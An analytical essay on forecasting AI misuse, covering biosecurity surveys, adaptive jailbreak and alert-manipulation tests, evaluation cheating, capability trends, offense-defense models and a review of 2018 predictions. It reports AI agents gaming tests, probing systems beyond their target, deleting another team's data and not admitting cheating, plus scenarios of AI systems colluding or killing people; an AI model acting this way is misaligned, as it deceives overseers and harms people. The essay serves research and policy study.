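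Oddly, the experts estimated a lower risk when half of non-experts could make a live virus than when AI passed a difficult exam. They may have thought that an AI system able to pass the exam would also help trained biologists, or they may have been unable to distinguish between such small probabilities.

Unlike the cyber models, the survey includes a response by defenders. But respondents estimated the risk if the safeguards were in place, so a forecaster still has to estimate how likely that is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that governments and companies adopt them, the risk in the influenza scenario is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.25, or about 1 per cent.

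Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner, SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This doesn't show that the risk immediately rose to 1.5 per cent, because a good exam result makes an epidemic more likely only if the model also gives practical help to someone who wants to cause one. A later experiment tested part of the link between exam results and practical help.

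*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. After eight weeks, five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) had completed all three core tasks.

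The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. Virologists had expected 30 and 40 per cent, and people with good forecasting records 8 and 16. When they learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. (Their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents.)

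The trial is good evidence that AI did not help novices nearly as much as forecasters expected. But so few novices succeeded that AI could still have doubled their chances, or halved them. The trial also tested novices with the AI models of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Their estimate only about doubled, presumably because skill is one of several things needed to cause an outbreak.

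### Static and adaptive tests

The experts' figure of 0.4 per cent applies only if the safeguards work. To check whether they do, testers often use a static test, in which the attacks are fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same safeguards. The table shows how often attackers got harmful answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. Llama Guard 3 is a filter from Meta, and SafeHarbor looks up safety rules in a stored collection.

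| Test | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, plain requests | 25.9% | 2.8% | 15.0% | 0.9% |
| Static, attacks prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Adaptive, one automated attacker | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| Adaptive, another automated attacker | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about nine-tenths of the plain requests that would otherwise have worked, but only a fifth of one adaptive attacker's otherwise successful requests and almost none of the other's. A forecaster who had only the results for plain requests would have expected misuse to fall far more than it did.

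Le and colleagues' own system did much better because it also adapts. After each conversation, an AI judge decides whether the model did something harmful. If it did, the system writes a general rule against that kind of failure, and gives the model the most relevant rules with later requests. The system's lead was smaller with Kimi K3, a model that was already harder to attack than DeepSeek's. One adaptive attacker had a success rate of 10.5 per cent against it there, compared with 13.9 per cent against SafeHarbor. The attackers had a limited number of tries, so we don't know how the system would do against an attacker who kept trying.

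Repeated tries also mattered in a test of AI systems that defend company networks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company whose security software raises alerts, and had an AI model decide whether to close each one or send it to a human analyst. Manipulations that Canale prepared in advance got a small model to close only one attack case and a stronger model, Gemini 4, to close none.

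Canale then let an attacker see each decision and try again. The small model had already closed 19 of 46 attack cases by mistake, without manipulation. The attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the other 27 on the first try and 56 per cent within eight tries, bringing the total to 34 of 46. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 cases without manipulation. The attacker got it to close 17 per cent of the rest on the first try and no others within four tries.

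The success rate on a first try underestimates what a persistent attacker can do, but a forecaster can't correct for this by assuming that each try is independent. If every try had an independent 22 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight tries would succeed 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.78⁸). The true figure was 56 per cent, because some cases were harder than others. For Gemini 4, the same calculation gives 52 per cent after four tries, three times the true figure.

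An adaptive test can also be too pessimistic. Canale's attacker learned after every try whether the alert was closed, which a real intruder often wouldn't know. A company also doesn't have to let the AI model decide alone. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when it was highly confident. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks from that system and failed each time. That is a small sample, and the tests ran in a simulation with unusually complete records.

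The largest tests of safeguards on public AI models are competitions with prizes for getting around them. The security company Gray Swan held one in November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all, so this average combines very different success rates for skilled and unskilled attackers.

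Some evidence suggests that safeguards have become harder to break. In a competition that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or one in 29. In November 2026 the rate was one in 36. This is weak evidence, because the models, the tasks and probably many of the participants were different.

The differences between models are much larger. In the 2026 competition, attackers needed about 330 attempts per break against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and about nine against the easiest model to break, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker can choose which model to use, so a forecast needs the effort required to break the easiest model that is capable enough for the attack, rather than the average over all models. After breaking the model, the attacker still has to do something harmful with the answer.

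### Gaming the measure

Links became a worse guide to the quality of web pages once spammers started making them to fool Google. Similarly, a developer who wants to top a public leaderboard can train a model on questions much like those in the test, which raises the score more than the underlying skill. A forecaster who doesn't allow for this will overestimate what the model can do, both for attackers and for everyone else. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data.

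If a developer trains a model to resist the attacks in a well-known safety test, its safeguards will look stronger than they are against new attacks. A forecaster may then expect too little misuse, even if they are right about the model's capability.

AI models can also distort their test scores by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. In its hacking tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Every model UK AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't the target. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it was not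 supposed to have.

Undetected cheating makes a capability forecast too high. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 60, it has shown that it can do 45. But counting every cheat as a failure may make the forecast too low, because the model might have solved some of those 15 honestly. The number it can solve without cheating is between 45 and 60. UK AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no successful cheating remains in the results. Asking the models whether they cheated is not enough, because they did not reliably admit it.

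No single correction works for all models. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. UK AISI found no clear connection between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

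Differences in how often models cheat can distort a trend as well as a single score. Suppose an older model can solve 40 per cent of a test honestly and passes another 20 per cent by cheating, while a newer model can solve 55 per cent honestly and passes another 1 per cent by cheating. A forecaster would see the score fall from 60 to 56 per cent, even though the share solved honestly rose by 15 percentage points.

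How the model cheated also matters for a forecast about attackers. Finding a test's answers online is no help in attacking real victims, but breaking into a neighbouring system might be very useful. In one UK AISI test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage. A forecaster who recorded only that the model had failed the task would have missed the attempted break-in, which was more important.

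### What longer tasks mean for attackers

The nonprofit METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers could check.

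At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, since 2^(12/3.6) is roughly 10. Harm may not grow at the same rate. A model with a 27-hour horizon will usually manage an attack that would take a skilled person 5 hours, but seldom one that would take 200. A model from a year later, with a 270-hour horizon, will manage the 200-hour attack more often than not, but has little room to improve on the 5-hour one. The added harm depends on how many profitable attacks fall between those lengths, which the trend doesn't show.

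The trend is more reliable as a guide to when an attack will come within reach. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at the current rate would shift the predicted date by only about four months.

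A success rate of one in two is plenty for an attacker who loses nothing by failing and can move on to another victim, but it is less attractive if failure is dangerous. If each failure has a one in five chance of ending the attacker's career, an attacker who succeeds half the time has a 17 per cent chance of getting caught before the first success, and one who succeeds a tenth of the time has a 64 per cent chance. Spies who must not fail at all would want to know the horizon at 99 per cent reliability. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

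METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of an automatic check scoring it. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

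Some parts of an attack resemble the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. An intruder can tell at once whether a program ran or a password worked, so progress on checkable software tasks will probably carry over to breaking in. Choosing a victim worth attacking depends more on judgement. In Herley's account, the main limit on bank theft was recruiting people to move the money, which no software task measures.

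A longer time horizon also helps the network's defenders. A model that can do 27 hours' worth of skilled work looking for a way in can also do that much work looking for flaws to repair. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly each side uses it.

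## How attack and defence change over time

Arms races between attackers and defenders tend to repeat the same steps. Someone develops a new capability, such as a program that finds flaws in software. Some time later, attackers gain access to it and use it to attack. Defenders take time to protect most of the targets, and once they have, attackers look for another method.

The attacker lag is the time from when a capability first exists anywhere to when attackers can use it. The defender lag is the time from when a capability or weakness becomes known to when defenders have protected most targets. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Many computer owners had still not installed the fix.

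### Spammers against a filter that expects them

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was an early attempt to model this cycle. It treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Some existing programs already allowed for mail that changes over time, but not for changes that spammers make in response to the filter.

The filter blocks a message if the combined score of its words is above a threshold. In most of the tests, each word the spammer added or replaced counted as a loss of 1, and getting a message through counted as a gain of 20. Suppose a message is 6 points over the threshold and each innocent word added lowers its score by half a point. The spammer can get it through by adding 12 words, for a net gain of 8. If the message were 12 points over, it would need 24 words, for a net loss of 4, so the spammer wouldn't add them.

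A filter that knows this can work backwards. When a message x′ arrives, it considers every spam message x that a spammer would have disguised as x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

If the spammer would send a message unchanged, that message counts as its own original. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed when blocking a wanted message counted as ten times as bad as missing spam.

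| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects disguises |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter blocked two of the 2,412 wanted messages, while the new filter blocked none when spammers added words. Spammers now disguised most of their messages, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be wanted. The mail came from the linguists' discussion list, and tests on it overstate how well filters work.

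The results also depend on each side knowing the other's costs and on the spammer knowing exactly how the ordinary filter scores words. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough to beat it. The 2018 paper *Adversarial classification* treats the attacker's aims as uncertain but still calls the 2004 approach pioneering.

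In the tests behind the table, each side moved only once. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, with the spammer adding words to its messages, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. A forecaster who expected each round to resemble the last would have been wrong every time. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent to the filter. The filter learned that spam contained them, so the spammer dropped them. The words then appeared mostly in wanted mail and looked innocent again, so the spammer went back to them.

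Police or companies also sometimes take down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers like Storm, by seizing the machines that control it. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) studied a decade of spam from 260 internet providers in 60 countries. Most takedowns reduced spam in the short term, but few had a lasting effect. Even takedowns that helped worldwide made matters worse in some countries.

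Spam may have recovered after takedowns partly because hijacked computers were so cheap. At the prices Levchenko and colleagues found in Asia, a spammer could replace 100,000 of them for $500 to $1,000. A forecaster who extrapolated from the drop in spam after a takedown would therefore overestimate the takedown's lasting effect. But spam's share of email eventually fell, so defenders can make progress even if few of their individual actions have a lasting effect.

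### When both sides invest more

AI may let attackers and defenders search for software flaws much faster at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked which side gains when both increase their efforts equally. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. The expected number that only the attackers know about is

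A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and both sides find 10, attackers have 10 × 0.9 = 9 that defenders missed. If both find 50, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 if both find 90, and to zero if both find all 100. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones. As both put in more effort, defenders eventually find nearly all of them, leaving attackers little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. In the Second World War, Germany benefited because France had not extended its border fortifications along Belgium. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have been able to close that gap.

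Some contests never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose a ship fires two missiles at each incoming one, and each of the ship's missiles has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the incoming missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100, so the ship fares worse as both sides fire more. It probably can't solve this by filling the sky with missiles, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the sky without this problem, but the two are far from certain.

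We can't easily tell which side of the peak software is on. With early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Firefox's security fixes rose from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Defenders are well past the peak if Firefox had 300 flaws but have barely started if it had 10,000, and we can't tell which is true from the number of fixes alone.

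The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides' AI systems tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, since fewer flaws are known only to attackers. The model also leaves out new flaws. In practice, programmers keep adding them, so defenders must find old flaws faster than new ones appear.

Some writers doubt that new technology usually shifts the balance between attack and defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) supports this view partly with a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that such deaths don't measure the balance. The objection is fair because countries may avoid wars when attacks would be devastating. Even if Tabarrok is right about the long run, attackers could have an advantage for the months or years that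 a technology forecast covers.

### A head start of six and a half months

Garfinkel and Dafoe count only flaws that defenders don't know about. But attackers can still exploit a known flaw until people install the fix, so a forecaster also needs to know how long that takes.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared closed AI models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Suppose defenders can use a new closed model to find bugs as soon as it exists, while attackers have to wait 6.5 months for an open equivalent. If defenders patch weaknesses at a steady rate, the share still unpatched after *t* months is

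share = exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average number of months that a weakness stays unpatched. If τ is 3, then exp(−6.5/3), or 11 per cent, of the weaknesses remain when attackers arrive. If τ is 12, 58 per cent remain. The table also gives results for a three-month gap, Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap in general capability.

| Average time to patch | Unpatched after 6.5 months | Unpatched after 3 months |
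|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 37% |
| 12 months | 58% | 78% |

Defenders who patch in an average of three months are better off when open models are a short way behind than slow defenders are when open models are far behind. A forecaster who knows only the size of this gap therefore can't say how many unpatched flaws attackers will find when open models catch up.

Other estimates of the gap in hacking ability are somewhat shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model released about four months earlier, in February 2026. These groups use different tests, so their figures don't clearly show whether the gap is still shrinking.

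The chance of a break-in can also be much higher than the share of weaknesses left unpatched, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a company's network has 20 serious weaknesses, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of being unpatched. The chance that at least one remains is about 90 per cent (1 − 0.89²⁰).

### What the calculation leaves out

Attackers don't always have to wait for an open model. If they steal the closed one after a month, 72 per cent of weaknesses remain when τ is 3, and 92 per cent when τ is 12. They can also use a closed model on its owner's computers if they get past its safeguards, which may leave defenders with no head start. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* mentions Anthropic's late 2025 disclosure that an attacker had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign.

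Some systems never receive a patch, because the maker has gone out of business or the owner has forgotten about them. If a tenth of all weaknesses are never patched, the share still open after 6.5 months rises from 11 to 20 per cent when τ is 3, and from 58 to 62 per cent when τ is 12. Abandoned systems matter most when other systems are patched quickly, since they account for about half of the weaknesses still open when τ is 3.

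Programmers also keep writing new code, which brings new weaknesses. Suppose the weaknesses added each month equal 2 per cent of the original number, and defenders patch them at the same rate as the old ones. After 6.5 months, the total is 17 per cent of the original number when τ is 3 and 68 per cent when τ is 12. It eventually levels off at 6 and 24 per cent respectively. Companies that use AI to write more code could raise these figures, unless they also use it to check the code before release.

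A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But the fixes can be public before users receive them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

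Turning a software fix into an attack used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. An attacker still has to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection, but a forecaster who used the delays from 2017 or 2020 would probably overestimate how long defenders have.

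### Adaptation buffers

Some researchers want governments and companies to use the attacker lag deliberately. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limits on AI systems will become harder to maintain as the systems get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

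Bernardi and colleagues recommend also changing the world that AI systems will enter. For example, AI might help criminals write convincing emails to a weapons company's staff and steal its secrets. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise false emails, and keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked.

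In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous capability spreads. She argues against trying to prevent that spread indefinitely, which she compares to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

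Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a capability, and researchers can predict the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. Three months' warning would reduce the 58 per cent in the calculation to 45 per cent if defenders could work as fast without the new model as with it. In practice they would work more slowly without it, but they could still replace old software and train staff.

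In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the calculation, two extra weeks reduce the remaining weaknesses by about 14 per cent if τ is 3 months, but by only 4 per cent if τ is 12. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models.

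Critics think the buffer is already too short to be useful. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with official warnings that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, and wrote that open models had closed the gap. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn expects almost anyone with some savings to be able to run GLM-5.3 Flash against real services day and night. Estimates from AISI and Epoch AI show that a gap of some months remained, so Uren overstated how far open models had caught up. But a few months may be of little use to an organisation that takes a year to patch.

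Attackers also seem to act quickly once an open model is released. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. These discussions don't show how many attacks followed.

Toner names other ways the plan could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Operators of power grids and water systems might find it too hard to change their security practices in time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

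Delays can also hurt defenders. A hospital that has to wait for the open model gets it on the same day as the attackers, so it has no head start of its own. It still benefits from the delay if its software vendors had early access and it installs their fixes promptly. A buffer's value therefore depends on who gets access during it as well as how long it lasts.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far more capable than people within a few years. In one of its endings, an AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, predicted how hacking and security would develop up to the end of 2027.

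Dean measures hacking ability by a time horizon like METR's, but based on how long a task would take a top team of five people. He rates a company's security by which attackers would probably fail to steal its model weights within two months. A company at level 3 has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a criminal syndicate with up to $1 million to spend, and one at level 5 has the same chance of stopping a leading state with up to $1 billion. The table gives his forecast for a fictional company that leads American AI.

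| Date | Length of hacking task | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 2 |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 3 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 4 |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 5 |

In the scenario, China steals the company's best model in early 2027, and the US government then helps the company improve its security. Each country tries to sabotage the other's AI research, while AI systems on both sides repair flaws and invent new defences. By December 2027, American attacks slow Chinese progress by 40 per cent and Chinese attacks slow American progress by 5 per cent. Dean tentatively expects that in 2028 both countries will approach a limit that favours defence.

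Some of these figures rest on small polls of security specialists. In one, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model before 2030. Dean based his estimate of the advantage needed for successful sabotage on a poll of about ten people. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the forecast does account for attackers and defenders both adapting throughout.

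The scenario's ending is more open to that criticism. In July, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI system gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, found this inconsistent with a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI system can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

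In the scenario, the AI system kills people with engineered diseases. Buterin estimates that better air could reduce transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, that number would fall below one and the disease would die out.

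But this works only if the measures are used almost everywhere. If a tenth of infections would happen in places with none of them, each patient would still infect 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 15/18 = 2.25 others, and the disease would keep spreading. As with abandoned computer systems, a small unprotected share can undo much of the benefit. Buterin accepts that many of his measures would be hard to introduce quickly in today's world, but he argues that the world in the scenario is far more capable. He also thinks that even a fair chance that the attack would fail might deter the AI system from attempting it.

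In computer security, he expects a superhuman bug-finder to help attackers greatly if they alone have it. If developers have one too, they can find the bugs before releasing their software. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders win once they can find nearly every flaw. Mozilla's experience offers some support because it shows that a developer can find many bugs with AI, but it doesn't show that a developer can find them all.

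*Shanzson AI 2027 timeline* reports that Kokotajlo agreed that slower AI progress would allow more defensive technology, and challenged Buterin to write a scenario of his own. The challenge was reasonable, because a list of possible defences leaves out who would build them, by when, and how the attacker would respond.

A reader commenting on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* raises a more serious difficulty. In the scenario, the best AI systems are allied with each other, and people would depend on them for the new defences. The systems could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. Buterin's argument therefore needs at least one strong AI system that would work for the defenders. He acknowledges a similar requirement for his defences against disease, which depend on local authorities that the leading AI system doesn't control and can't hack.

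He therefore wants capable AI to spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead. Toner's buffer, by contrast, depends on the defenders starting ahead. If the leading AI system were itself the attacker, the defenders would have no head start, and delaying the spread of similar systems could leave everyone else without a defence. Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and says she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans.

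## How forecasts of AI misuse have fared since 2018

It is too early to check *AI 2027*'s forecasts for the end of 2027, but some forecasts of AI misuse are old enough to compare with events. The best known is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), which described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack computers, people and politics. Its 26 authors included Helen Toner, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose later work on adaptation buffers and on attack and defence started from similar questions.

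*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, considers only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, which takes the forecast to early 2023, and adds a few hypotheses about later years. It also describes the attacks to expect soon "if adequate defenses are not developed". Much of it is therefore a fixed-defender forecast, though it states this condition openly. If a predicted attack never came, we can't easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or defenders prevented the attack.

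### Ten claims from 2018

Each claim below gets one of four marks. A claim is "borne out" if the predicted thing has happened outside a laboratory. It is "partly borne out" if only some of it has happened, or if nobody can show that the predicted growth occurred or that AI contributed. It is marked "not so far" if it is clear enough to recognise if it came true, but there is no known case. It is "too vague to judge" if it is hard to say what would count against it.

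In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence of real attacks has emerged since January 2025, and AI developers increasingly report that attackers use their models. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, reports that the number of published software flaws rose 105 per cent in a year and attributes the increase to AI models (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

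| Claim in 2018 | Mark | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will soon use machine learning in real cyberattacks | Borne out | AI companies and Britain's cyber security agency have reported such attacks |
| AI will speed up the discovery of software flaws | Borne out | Published flaws doubled in a year |
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic speech | Borne out | In 2019 an insurer reported that thieves had copied an executive's voice and stolen €220,000 from a British energy firm |
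| People will fake realistic recordings of politicians | Borne out | In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in a copy of President Joe Biden's voice |
| Access to powerful AI will become more restricted | Borne out | OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models |
| More attackers will send fraudulent messages tailored to each victim | Partly borne out | Attackers use AI to write messages, but no reliable count shows how many more they send |
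| Attacks on weaknesses in AI systems will become more typical | Partly borne out | Attackers have exploited AI products, and marketers have planted articles to sway AI assistants, but there is no earlier count to compare |
| Drone attacks will outpace defences | Partly borne out | In 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries hit bombers at Russian air bases, but human pilots did much of the work |
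| Ransomware that uses AI-found flaws will infect hundreds of millions of devices | Not so far | No known outbreak comes close |
| Attacks will become more difficult to attribute | Too vague to judge | There is no agreed measure of difficulty |

The score of five out of ten doesn't measure the 2018 report's overall accuracy, because the report contains dozens of claims and a different selection could give a different score. The five claims that came true were also fairly safe. Each was a prediction that something would happen or increase, with no number or firm date, so it became more likely to come true with each passing year.

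The ransomware claim comes from a story about a program called WannaLaugh, in which tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Brundage and colleagues offered it as an illustration, not a definite forecast. Even 10 million payments would total €3 billion, while reported ransomware losses in the United States were below $282 million in 2025. But the story's order of events looks sensible: big companies use AI to find and fix flaws first, organised criminals get the same tools a year or two later, and old phones and household devices remain vulnerable. Talos dates the current surge in discovered flaws to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, so on the story's timetable criminals would get such tools in 2027 or 2028.

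People at the time disagreed about when attackers would start using AI. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite in their 2018 report, 62 per cent of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected it to happen within 12 months. Good public evidence took much longer to appear, though attackers may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues had warned that it might be hard to tell an AI system's work from human labour or simple automation.

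They also expected large technology companies to defend their customers, as email providers had done with spam filters, and thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. The FBI's figures for 2025 fit the second forecast, since Americans reported losing at least 30 times as much to investment fraud as to ransomware. But the figures measure losses, not the difficulty of defence, and don't show how much of the fraud involved AI.

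### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic recording or image made or altered with AI. Brundage and colleagues feared that deepfakes would weaken the idea that "seeing is believing" and make genuine evidence easier to deny. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries voted, the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024*. The nearly 1,500 experts it surveyed ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

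The New Hampshire calls came later that month and told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary election. A political consultant had commissioned them, and a US regulator fined him $6 million. Biden won the primary easily.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined Wired magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, and concluded that it would usually have been cheap.

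Other counts used different definitions. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. Meta announced that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists, counted 215 incidents and found AI use in about four-fifths of the countries with competitive elections. This higher figure is consistent with the others because it includes every country where AI was used, whether for one harmless advertisement or a hundred forgeries.

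Kapoor and Narayanan think people who had these fears misjudged what limits political lies. If a liar can already edit a video or take a quotation out of context for almost nothing, AI saves little money, and the audience's demand for the lie matters more.

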